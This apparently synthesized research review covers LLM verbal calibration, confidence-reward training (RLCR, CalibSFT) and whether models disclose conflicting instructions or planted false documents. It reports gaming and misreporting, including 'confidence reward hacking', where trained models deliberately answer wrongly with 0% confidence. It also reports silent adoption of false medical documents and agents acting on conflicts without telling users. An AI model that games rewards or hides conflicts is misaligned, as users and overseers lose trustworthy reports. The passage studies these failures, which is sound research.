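These results may differ from Gemma's because the models gave their ratings at different points. Gemma rated answers it had already given, and its ratings drew on a stored evaluation and separated right from wrong answers moderately well. In Miao and Ungar's main comparison, the models rated their chance of solving problems they had not yet attempted, so they had no finished answer to evaluate. The studies also used different models, and their results may not carry over to much larger ones.

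### Hedging words

People who use a chatbot seldom ask it for a percentage, so they judge its confidence from its wording. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, measured the gap between how sure a model is of a claim and how decisive its wording sounds. For example, if a model is equally likely to give two contradictory answers, its response should hedge. They found that models were poor at matching their wording to their confidence, but their measure assumes that a phrase should mean the same to the model as it does to people.

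A model could use "perhaps" in its own way and still use it consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. To estimate a model's internal confidence in a sentence *s*, they generated *K* more responses to the same question and counted how many contradicted it:

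$$\text{conf}(s) = 1 - \frac{\text{responses that contradict } s}{K}$$

If a model writes "I think the treaty dates from 1912" and 3 of 10 further responses give another year, the model's confidence in the sentence is 0.7. The average over all sentences with "I think" is the confidence the model associates with that phrase in that dataset.

Within a dataset, these averages were fairly stable, differing from the model's confidence in new sentences by 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. On other datasets the difference was 0.12 to 0.29. For GPT-5 it rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so a reader who had learned what GPT-5 means by a phrase on one kind of question could misjudge its confidence on another.

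Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the most consistent models, with a difference of only 0.12 on other datasets. But its phrases all went with similar levels of confidence, which varied by about 8% of their average. Like a model that always states 57.5%, it was consistent partly because its choice of phrase conveyed little about its confidence.

For most models, whether they hedge at all is much more informative than whether they write "probably" or "I think". Most models ranked phrases in a similar order across datasets when Liu and Cohan included "no hedge" as one of the phrases. When they excluded it, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it stayed about the same for Qwen3-1.7B. Telling models that they had good access to their own uncertainty made the phrases even less distinct in all four models that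 Liu and Cohan tried this on.

Agreement among samples is only an indirect measure of internal confidence. A model that repeats a misconception in every sample counts as fully confident, even if activity inside the network would indicate some uncertainty.

### The Delegate Game

A model's choices can also reveal its confidence. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts a method from animal research, in which animals can skip trials when they are unsure. In the paper's Delegate Game, a model can answer each question itself or pass it to a teammate, and it aims to maximize the team's correct answers. The prompt includes the teammate's results on earlier questions, so the model can estimate the teammate's accuracy.

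Suppose the model and its teammate would each get 60 of 100 questions right. If the model delegates at random, the team should still get about 60. If it delegates exactly the 40 questions it would get wrong, the teammate should get about 24 of those right, for a total of 84. To benefit, the model has to pick out the questions it is likely to get wrong, but it doesn't have to state its confidence.

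Ackerman first tested the models on the same questions without a teammate. He then measured how strongly their success on this test predicted their decision to answer in the game, after accounting for visible features such as the question's length and topic. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, many of these correlations were clearly above zero, but the highest was only 0.3. For models that reveal token probabilities, he also tested how well their uncertainty over the answer options in the first test predicted the decision, and the highest correlation was nearly 0.5. Newer models generally did better.

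Good game scores were rarer. In an interim report, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, eight of 11 models improved their accuracy on multiple-choice science questions, but only two did on short factual questions. In the later study, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's accuracy above what the better of the two players would have achieved alone, by 5.4 percentage points on the science questions and 8.6 on the factual ones.

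A model can score low and still have a confidence signal. OpenAI's models tended to answer too many questions themselves, and some models rarely delegated even to a teammate with a perfect record. Models also changed their answers between the first test and the game nearly 30% of the time, so the first test is an imperfect measure of what they knew during the game.

The models also relied on visible signs of difficulty, which often predicted their decisions at least as well as their own earlier results did. Some of these signs were misleading. For example, several models were more likely to delegate factual questions with numerical answers, although they had done better than average on them. They seem to have followed a general idea of which questions are hard, even where it didn't apply to them.

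## Training models to state calibrated confidence

Models may overstate their confidence partly because of how developers score their answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess like this because most tests give no credit for "I don't know", while a guess has some chance of earning credit.

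### Why guessing pays

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A model with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average if it guesses and 0 if it declines to answer, so guessing is better even when the chance of being right is 1 in 365. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks score answers this way. DeepSeek's accuracy reward for R1-Zero created the same incentive to guess.

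They propose telling the model, as part of each question, that a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points and that "I don't know" scores 0. Answering then pays only when

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad\text{that is, when } p > t$$

With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model with a 60% chance of being right would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it should abstain. With an 80% chance, it would average 0.2 points, so it should answer.

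*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later journal version, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower. In another test, each of four leading models answered every question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also accuracy, so a developer who chose models by accuracy alone would reject the change.

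The arithmetic shows that such scoring rewards guessing, but not how much of models' overconfidence the scoring causes. The way models usually word their answers is at least consistent with this explanation. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged only 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedging separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.56).

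### Learning from examples and listeners

An early remedy was to fine-tune a model on examples of suitable confidence. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) did this with GPT-3 on elementary mathematics, training it to state confidence that matched its measured accuracy. The problems that are hard for GPT-3 differ from those that are hard for people, so it could not succeed by copying human expressions of doubt. Its stated confidence did more than restate its token probabilities, and it became reasonably well calibrated, even on types of question it had not trained on, though these were also elementary mathematics.

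Refusal training teaches a model when to decline. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites the example of R-Tuning (Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which trains models to say "I don't know". LACIE (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) uses a second model as a listener. The listener judges how confident an answer sounds, and the speaker's reward depends on that judgment. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that LACIE encouraged models to abstain when they were unsure.

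Like other labels collected before training, fixed examples can go out of date. Reinforcement learning avoids this by scoring the model's current answers.

### A reward for accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add one term to the usual reward for correct answers. They call the method Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards, or RLCR. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. If *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

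$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − *q*)², and a wrong one earns −*q*². If the answer has a true chance *p* of being right, the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p\,[1-(1-q)^2] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The stated confidence affects only the last term, which is zero when *q* = *p* and lowers the reward otherwise. The model therefore gets the highest average reward, *p*², by stating the true probability. The table gives the average reward for an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

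| Stated confidence | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.36 − 0.04 = 0.32 |
| 60% | 0.36 |
| 0% | 0.36 − 0.36 = 0 |

The reward still favors accuracy, because the expected reward, *p*², rises with *p*, the chance that the answer is right. An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.64, compared with 0.36 for an answer with a 60% chance.

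The squared term alone would not have this effect. Its best average value is −*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the answer is correct, so an answer with a 60% chance of being correct scores at best −0.24 on average. A model trained only for calibration could instead get the maximum score of 0 by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence in it.

This reward is closely related to the penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose. Suppose an examiner picks the threshold *t* at random, with density 2(1 − *t*), so that low thresholds are more likely, and counts the model as answering only if *q* is above *t*. The average score for a right answer is then

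$$\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-q)^2$$

and for a wrong answer it is

$$-\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = -q^2$$

These are exactly RLCR's rewards. Tan and colleagues prove the general connection between the two approaches. A model that states 60% confidence is in effect answering at every threshold below 0.6 and abstaining at every threshold above it.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

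Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining information from several paragraphs. For some questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so that the model had good reason for doubt. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other accuracy | Other ECE | Other AUROC |
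|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The paper's abstract states that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration, which is true for every dataset except HotpotQA, where the calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37. The trained model's accuracy and calibration error on HotpotQA add up to 100%, and its AUROC is no better than chance, so it apparently reported near-certainty for almost every answer. Its calibration error fell only because more of its answers were right.

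RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one percentage point and almost eliminated the calibration error. Much of the improvement in calibration came from lowering confidence overall. The Brier score fell from 0.37 with ordinary training to 0.21, but a model with the same accuracy that always stated 62% confidence would have scored about 0.235. The AUROC of 0.69 is better evidence that the trained model's stated confidence partly separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

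On the other datasets, RLCR's error was less than half that of ordinary training but seven times its error on HotpotQA. A second experiment, with training on mathematics, had a similar result, with RLCR's error at 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 elsewhere. On unfamiliar questions, the model could also be highly confident in contradictory answers. For example, it might date a treaty to 1912 with 70% confidence in one run and to 1913 with 60% confidence in another, a total of 130% even though at most one date can be right.

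### When a wrong answer earns more

RLCR gives the correctness and confidence terms equal weight. Tan and colleagues tested giving the squared confidence term a weight *k*. The best average reward for an answer with probability *p* of being correct is then *p* − *kp*(1 − *p*). With *k* = 2, this equals *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative whenever *p* is below one half. A model with a 40% chance of being right can expect at most −0.08, but it can get 0 by deliberately answering wrongly and stating 0% confidence. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking. They show that ruling out this incentive requires *k* to be at most 1 for this kind of reward.

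They trained Qwen 2.5 3B with several rewards. The table shows its accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs missing.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR (*k* = 1) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| *k* = 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Squared term alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With *k* = 2, the model lost about 16% of its correct answers on easy questions and 54% on hard ones, as we would expect if it gave up when it was unlikely to be right. Its accuracy fell to almost zero at every level on DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, but hardly changed on another mathematics set and on the original HotpotQA. The incentive evidently doesn't always take effect, and Tan and colleagues don't establish when it does.

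Some models that gave up wrote "Unknown" with 0% confidence. That might be what a user wants, since a one-point penalty for wrong answers would also make abstaining the best choice when the model's chance of being right is below 50%. However, these rewards give "Unknown" and an invented answer the same score if both come with 0% confidence. A user who wanted the model's best guess would also get neither a guess nor a useful estimate.

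Removing the incentive doesn't guarantee good results either. Tan and colleagues say that training with rewards that meet their conditions produced largely similar accuracy to ordinary training. But with one of these rewards, a hybrid of the squared and logarithmic penalties, accuracy on the easy DeepMath questions was only 33%, compared with 53% for ordinary training.

Rewards that are maximized by the same stated confidence can also differ in how they penalize deviations from it. RLCR's loss, (*q* − *p*)², is the same whether the stated confidence is 10 points too high or 10 points too low. Tan and colleagues designed rewards that penalize one of these errors more than the other, and models trained with them generally erred in the direction that was penalized less. A developer who considers overconfidence worse than underconfidence could use a reward that penalizes overconfidence more.

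### Models that keep using the same numbers

Even a well-designed reward can only teach a model about confidence values it tries. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from three open models before any confidence training. Each model almost always stated one of a few high values, including when it was wrong, and fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 50%.

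Reinforcement learning changes such habits slowly. Let π<sub>i</sub> be the probability that the model states value *i*, *u*<sub>i</sub> the average reward for stating it, and *J* the model's average reward over all values. If η<sub>i</sub> is the score from which the network computes π<sub>i</sub>, training pushes that score in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

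Suppose a model has a 40% chance of being right and states either 95% or 40%. Counting only the squared term, the average reward is −0.54 for stating 95% and −0.24 for stating 40%, so 40% is better. If the model states 40% once in a thousand times, the push towards it is about 0.001 × 0.30 = 0.0003. If it states 40% once in five times, the push is about 0.2 × 0.24 = 0.048, or 160 times as strong.

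Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B kept using a few confidence values throughout RLCR training. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder of two mathematics tests, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times, and each response gets a confidence target halfway between the share of right answers and its own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 20 of the 50 answers are right, the share is 0.4, so the target is 0.7 for a right answer and 0.2 for a wrong one. The average target is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4, the same as the share of right answers, so calibration is preserved for the question as a whole.

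Because 61% of the confidence targets are 0 or 1, CalibSFT draws an equal number of examples for each target value so that the model trains on the whole range. The model learns reasoning only from correct responses, but it learns to state confidence from both correct and incorrect ones. The table shows average results for Qwen3-8B, which was trained on mathematics, across eight mathematics datasets and eight others.

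| Training | Mathematics ECE | Mathematics AUROC | Other ECE | Other AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR only | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

CalibSFT also lowered the calibration error with four other reinforcement learning methods, and on average it did not reduce accuracy. There is a good case for using it, but Wang and colleagues overstate the problem. In their own test results, RLCR alone raised AUROC on mathematics from 0.719 to 0.824, although they say it failed to improve the separation of right from wrong answers during training. A narrow range of starting values seems to slow learning but not prevent it.

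The second row also shows that fine-tuning alone can transfer poorly. Outside mathematics, CalibSFT alone lowered the calibration error but left the model worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than before any training. Before RLCR, Damani and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 500 examples with uncertainty analyses by DeepSeek-R1. Calibration improved, but accuracy outside mathematics was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR alone. CalibSFT avoided such a loss, perhaps because it uses the model's own responses, although the two studies also used different models.

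### Doubt during the reasoning or at the end

A confidence score at the end of a response comes too late to influence the answer. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* compares such scores with a special marker that the model writes during its reasoning whenever it is unsure of a fact. When the marker appears, software can look up a document before the model answers.

For the final score, the researchers used a reward of 2*q* − *q*² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one, which is equivalent to RLCR's reward. During training, the calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of wrong answers with confidence above 70% fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

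The marker has its own reward, with an extra penalty for using it more than twice.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| No marker | 5 | −2 |
| Marker | 3.5 | 0 |

If a model has a chance *p* of being right, its expected reward is 5*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 7*p* − 2 without a marker and 3.5*p* with one. Using the marker therefore gives a higher expected reward when *p* is below 4/7, or about 57%. A more accurate answer raises the expected reward in both cases.

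Across six datasets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59%. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but some of that gain may come from more responses ending with an answer in the required form, which rose from 59% to nearly 100%.

The researchers also trained a probe on the network's activity around the first marker to decide when to look something up. On a development set, this combination caught 88% of the wrong answers, and 83% of the answers it flagged were wrong. If about 71% of all answers were wrong, as in the six-dataset test, the 83% would be only 12 percentage points better than flagging every answer.

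The two signals suit different uses. A final score of 40% can help a user decide whether to accept an answer, while a marker beside a date could prompt a search for that date. Markers appeared throughout the responses, not just at the end. However, the reward is the same wherever the marker appears, so training does not directly encourage the model to put it beside the doubtful fact. The probe's success suggests that activity near the marker contains information about whether the answer will be wrong, but it is not evidence that the marked step is the faulty one. Researchers could test this directly by correcting the marked fact in some runs and an unmarked one in others, then comparing how often the answer improves.

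### Calibrated doubt without its source

RLCR scores the answer and the confidence number but not the written analysis between them, so an invented reason for doubt receives the same reward as a true one if the number is equally accurate. When Damani and colleagues told the trained model to skip the analysis, its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.09 on HotpotQA, which is still fairly well calibrated, and from 0.21 to 0.26 on the other datasets. Writing an analysis also did little for the model rewarded only for correct answers, whose error fell from 0.37 to 0.34.

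A model can also state the same confidence for different reasons. Suppose it gets 80% of HotpotQA questions right when all the paragraphs are present and 30% when some are missing. It might state 30% because it detects that paragraphs are missing, or because the question is worded like ones it usually got wrong in training. Either way, it is calibrated on questions like these. If wording stops predicting difficulty in a new subject, a model that relies on it will state the wrong confidence there, which may explain part of the poor transfer in these studies.

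In the same paper, Damani and colleagues trained a separate classifier to predict from a question and a finished solution whether the answer was right. It separated right from wrong almost as well as RLCR on HotpotQA (AUROC 0.66 versus 0.69) and better on mathematics (0.78 versus 0.67). Good confidence estimates on familiar questions therefore don't require a model to report on its own computation. RLCR did better than the classifier on unfamiliar datasets (0.68 versus 0.58 after training on HotpotQA). Damani and colleagues suggest that RLCR benefits from using the same internal representations to solve a problem and to judge the solution. But the classifier started from the same base network, so the comparison is not a clean test of privileged access.

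The labels in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* blur the difference between the amount of doubt and its source. The paper calls wrong answers "epistemic" errors if the model's stated confidence is above 50%, and "aleatoric" errors otherwise. Normally, epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or ambiguity in the problem. A model that has never read about a treaty may give the wrong date with 20% confidence, and the paper would call that error aleatoric even though the doubt comes from missing knowledge.

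What a user should do next depends on why the model is uncertain. *Wrong with Confidence* includes questions that leave out a detail needed to answer them, such as which person or event they refer to. When models answered anyway, 52% of their answers were wrong, and they mentioned the missing detail or their assumption about it in only 27 of 471 answers. A model that stated 48% confidence in each answer would be perfectly calibrated on these questions, but the user would still not learn that adding a name to the question might have resolved the doubt.

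## Whether models disclose conflicting instructions and evidence

Like a missing detail, a conflict between instructions or sources can create doubt that the user can often resolve, but only if they know about it. Two instructions may contradict each other, or a document may disagree with what the model learned in training. Researchers can plant such conflicts deliberately, so they know which conflict the model should disclose.

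The full design has three measurements. To test recognition, researchers ask the model directly whether a prompt contains a conflict. To test disclosure, they give it the ordinary task in a separate session and check whether the answer mentions the conflict unasked. They also record which side the answer takes. If a model recognises 90 of 100 conflicts but mentions only 20, it failed to mention at least 70 that it could recognise. Asking directly can also suggest to the model that a conflict exists, so the design needs conflict-free prompts as a control, just as tests with hints need cases where the hint made no difference.

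### Two personas with equal standing

Lee and colleagues gave five small to mid-sized models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, prompts that each assigned two opposed personas, such as buyer and seller or conservative and progressive. They tested eight pairs, each with 20 ordinary tasks and one question about whether the personas were compatible. When asked directly, the models acknowledged the incompatibility 72% of the time, but they stated it in only 22% of their answers to the ordinary tasks. Another 36% of those answers mentioned some tension, and 42% gave no sign of it.

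The gap is probably real but smaller than measured. The direct question was about the personas in general, while an answer to a particular task may suit both personas and leave little conflict to disclose. The direct check also had no compatible pairs as a control. Llama 3.1 8B, which had the largest gap, reported a conflict in nearly every direct check, and it may do so whenever someone asks.

In 45% of the answers, the model took one persona's side. In 30%, it blended the two personas' views into an apparent compromise, which a reader might take for an even-handed answer. To check whether the compromises were even-handed, Lee and colleagues had another language model score each answer from −2 (fully one persona) to +2 (fully the other). Of the 4,348 compromises, 35% scored above or below 0, meaning they leaned toward one persona.

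| Pair | Compromises | At the midpoint | Leaning each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer and seller | 136 | 30% | 62% buyer, 7% seller |
| Quantitative and plain-speaking | 954 | 53% | 2% quantitative, 45% plain |
| Risk-seeking and risk-averse | 660 | 75% | 22% seeking, 3% averse |
| Conservative and progressive | 493 | 76% | 3% conservative, 21% progressive |

Someone might ask such a model what to offer for a bicycle listed at $500. Models with only the buyer persona made counter-offers averaging 58% to 74% of the asking price, and models with only the seller persona averaged 84% to 96%. An answer that praises the bicycle and suggests $320 would sound balanced, but that offer is 64% of the asking price, which is within the buyer persona's range.

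A second judge rated 54% of the compromises as off the midpoint, so the size of the effect depends on the judge. For some pairs, there is also evidence that doesn't rely on a judge. For example, many answers under the combined quantitative and plain-speaking prompt contained far fewer numbers than answers under the quantitative prompt alone. Part of the lean may come from the models' ordinary style, since their answers without a persona weren't always at the midpoint either.

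### Requirements that contradict each other

*ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used more concrete conflicts and included the missing control. It started with 100 detailed writing instructions and added requirements that contradicted existing ones. For example, one prompt asks for an email of exactly five sentences and later for at least ten. Annotators removed or revised ambiguous cases. Models then had to say whether each instruction contained a conflict, with the 100 original instructions mixed in as the control.

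GPT-4o averaged an F1 score of 84.9% on this task, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged 87.3%. Random guessing, the baseline that He and colleagues use, scores about 49%, but a model that reported a conflict every time would average about 66%. Llama 3.1 8B scored 65.9%, so its answers are no evidence that it can recognise conflicts, and its near-perfect record in Lee and colleagues' direct checks is less impressive as a result. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores imply that it caught nearly all the planted conflicts but also reported conflicts in about 26 of the 100 original instructions.

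When the task was to carry out the instructions, GPT-4o did not mention the conflict in 97.5% of cases with one or two conflicts. Claude 4.5 Sonnet alerted the user in 45%. It requested clarification in 36% and chose a solution itself in 9%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet disclosed conflicts more often when there were more of them, in 32% of cases with one or two conflicts and 64% with five or six. At least for the stronger models, failing to disclose a conflict is therefore mostly separate from failing to recognise it.

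Models usually don't disclose conflicts between instructions, even when one instruction outranks the other. *Control Illusion* (2025) tested conflicts between a developer's instruction and a lower-ranked one from the user, and models acknowledged the conflict in at most 20.3% of cases. When they did acknowledge it, they didn't always follow the developer's instruction, although GPT-4o almost always did.

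### Agents that act without comment

An agent is a model that acts through software tools, so its answer may be an action with no accompanying text. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (Pandey, 2026) tested agents that had both a memory of the user's past preferences and a developer's file of procedures, with equal standing as sources of instructions. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to deploy an application, but the memory gives an old server address and the procedure file requires a new one.

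In 89% of 1,383 runs with three open-weight models, the agent disclosed nothing about the contradiction. When it acted through a tool, it wrote no accompanying text 98.8% of the time. Much of this silence may come from a tendency to call tools without comment, whether or not there is a conflict. Whatever the cause, the user is not told about the contradiction, and the application may be on the wrong server before they find out.

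Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, found even less disclosure in 14 open-weight models. Their scenarios contained up to five incompatible instructions, such as different rules for capitalising the names of data fields. When two instructions conflicted, at most 2.92% of the replies that followed one of them also flagged the conflict or hedged. The researchers counted these replies with keyword patterns, which can miss unusual wording. Many of the tasks also called for a tool action or a fixed output format, where a warning would be out of place.

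A model's silence about a conflict matters more because users can't easily predict which side it will take. The choice often depends on where an instruction appears. When two conflicting lines were in the same message, the models tested by Laddha and colleagues followed the earlier one in 72% to 95% of the replies that obeyed either. When the lines were in separate messages, the share fell to between 23% and 63%. By contrast, in a study by He and colleagues, models more often satisfied the later requirement within a single instruction. The two studies used different models and tasks, so they don't directly contradict each other, but together they give users no simple rule for predicting the choice. In Pandey's study, moving the procedure file closer to the task made agents follow it more often on facts and procedures and less often on formatting.

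### Documents that contradict what a model knows

To study a knowledge conflict, researchers must first establish that the model knows the fact. Otherwise, a model that accepts a false document may simply not have known the fact. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, took questions on health, psychology and economics from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They kept only those that all five of their models answered correctly at least 80% of the time without any document. Of 150 questions, 86 passed this check and an earlier screening for plausible wrong answers. A language model then wrote documents that confidently argued for a wrong answer.

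One question describes a man with a stab wound to the chest. His neck veins are swollen, his heart sounds are inaudible and his breath sounds are normal. The right treatment is to drain the sac around the heart, but the planted document recommends draining the space around the lungs. A model that reads the document can respond in four ways.

| | Mentions the contradiction | Doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
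| Keeps its own answer | Recommends draining the heart sac and says that the document is wrong | Recommends draining the heart sac and ignores the document |
| Takes the document's answer | Notes the contradiction but recommends draining around the lungs (flagged adoption) | Recommends draining around the lungs (silent adoption) |

In the multiple-choice version, each model read the document, wrote a justification of two to four sentences and chose an option. Luo and colleagues also included questions from two older collections, checked in the same way. Every prompt contained a conflict, but only about a third of responses flagged it. The models chose the document's answer most of the time on every question set except one, which contained openly counterfactual claims. The psychology documents misled models most and drew the fewest warnings.

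The knowledge check strengthens the study, but it has limits. Choosing the right letter in four out of five attempts is good evidence that a model knows a fact, though perhaps not firmly enough to resist a detailed argument. The prompt also didn't specify whether to answer from the document or from general knowledge, so a model that treated the task as a reading exercise had some reason to choose the document's answer, but no good reason to leave the contradiction out of its justification.

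Every model was more likely to keep its own answer when it flagged the conflict. Flagging may help a model resist the document, but rejecting the document could equally lead to the flag, since the model has to explain the rejection. Gemini and Qwen models were the most likely to flag the conflict and still adopt the document's answer. For a careful reader, this is less harmful than adopting the answer without a flag, because the reader at least knows to check.

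Models sometimes note a conflict in their reasoning but leave it out of the answer. Luo and colleagues found that Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro marked the conflict much more often in their reasoning than in the justification for the user. Young found a similar gap for planted hints. Luo and colleagues describe silent adoption as a failure to register the conflict at all, but silence in the justification isn't enough to establish that.

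Claude Sonnet 5 did the reverse, flagging the conflict far more often in its justification than in its reasoning. Luo and colleagues don't explain this. The reasoning may have been too short to discuss the document, or the model may have assessed the document only while writing the justification. A reader would miss many of Claude's warnings by checking only the reasoning, and many of Gemini's by checking only the answer.

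### Realistic tasks and plausible errors

Luo and colleagues then put the documents into ordinary requests. In those with the stab-wound document, the user asked for help with either personal study notes or an emergency department's trauma protocol. GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the claim. Claude Sonnet 5 refused more often, especially when the stakes were high, but was less likely than GPT-5.4 to correct the claim when it did the task. Claude's refusals can protect patients even without a warning, so a disclosure rate alone doesn't measure how safely a model behaves.

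Warnings were about as common for a hospital protocol as for study notes. The document's plausibility mattered much more. Five models rated each document from 0 (scientifically impossible) to 3 (already true). As the average rating rose, the share of responses that flagged the conflict fell from nearly all to about a quarter.

Part of this relationship follows from how the researchers measured plausibility. The same models supplied the ratings, and a model that considers a claim impossible is more likely to object to it. The result still matters in practice, because the errors that models pass over are often the ones that users would also find hard to spot. Ratings by medical experts would show whether the documents that fool models are also plausible to experts.

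The ratings also complicate the idea that models recognise more than they disclose. In some cases, a model rated a document fully plausible when asked directly but objected to it when asked to use it. A direct question therefore doesn't always reveal everything a model can recognise. The task may lead the model to check details that a general request for a rating does not.

### Conflict signals inside the network

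A model might also encode a conflict in its internal activity without mentioning it in its reasoning or answer. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used probes to look for such signals. They studied conflicts between documents in the prompt, so their results don't directly address conflicts between a document and trained knowledge, which Luo and colleagues studied.

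Yang and colleagues sorted the conflicts into six types, including misinformation, claims from different dates and opposing political perspectives, and paired each conflicting prompt with a consistent one. They trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B to tell the two versions apart. For most types, the probes' AUROC exceeded 0.85 in the middle to late layers, and gpt-oss-20b showed similar trends. They call this latent awareness of conflict.

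They made the consistent versions mostly by removing evidence, which weakens that conclusion. For a misinformation conflict, they kept the correct documents and deleted the false ones, and for a conflict over dates, they kept only the evidence that fitted one date. Prompts about dates contained 2.26 pieces of evidence on average, so the consistent version often had just one. A probe could separate such pairs by detecting how much evidence the prompt contains. A better control would replace the conflicting document with an agreeing one of the same length.

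Prompt length probably doesn't fully explain the probe's performance. The probe performed close to chance when the conflict was in how news outlets with different politics framed the same event, even though the consistent versions again contained less evidence. It did well at every layer when documents openly affirmed and denied the same claim. These results are consistent with a signal that depends on explicit contradiction, though the two sets of documents also differed in other ways.

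As with other probes, even a clean signal wouldn't show that the model uses the information. Other results from Yang and colleagues suggest that this information often has little effect on how models use their sources. When prompts described several people with the same name, the first piece of evidence accounted for 69% of the measured influence on Llama's answers, although the prompts contained about three pieces on average.

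The study also doesn't report whether the models mentioned the conflicts that the probes detected, so it can't show that a model registered a particular conflict and then withheld it. Researchers could test this by comparing the probe's readings on prompts where a model discloses the conflict with those where it doesn't. If the readings are equally high, the information is present but doesn't reach the answer. If they are low when the model doesn't mention the conflict, the model isn't recognizing it. Strengthening the signal by steering would then show whether the signal can cause disclosure.

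### When a warning would be noise

Models don't need to warn users about every contradiction in their instructions. In an example from *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (2026), a user asks for a summary of the morning's emails without any senders' names, then asks who sent the one about a deadline. The paper treats this as a direct conflict, but most people would read the second request as an exception to the first, so a reply that began by pointing out the contradiction would waste the user's time.

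Some of the conflicts Yang and colleagues study aren't contradictions. Two diagnoses can both be right when one names a general syndrome and the other names the specific infection behind it, and a good answer gives both. For a question about Peter Cusack, one document describes a musician and another describes a rugby player. These documents don't disagree either, but a short note that two people share the name lets the user say which one they meant.

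Disclosure is most useful when resolving the conflict the other way would change the outcome and the user couldn't easily see that the model had made a choice. Someone who asked for an email of both five and ten sentences can count the sentences. But in one of Pandey's examples, the user wants to approve every database migration, while a procedure file includes an instruction for the agent to migrate immediately. If the agent follows the file without mentioning the conflict, the user may learn of it only after the database has changed.

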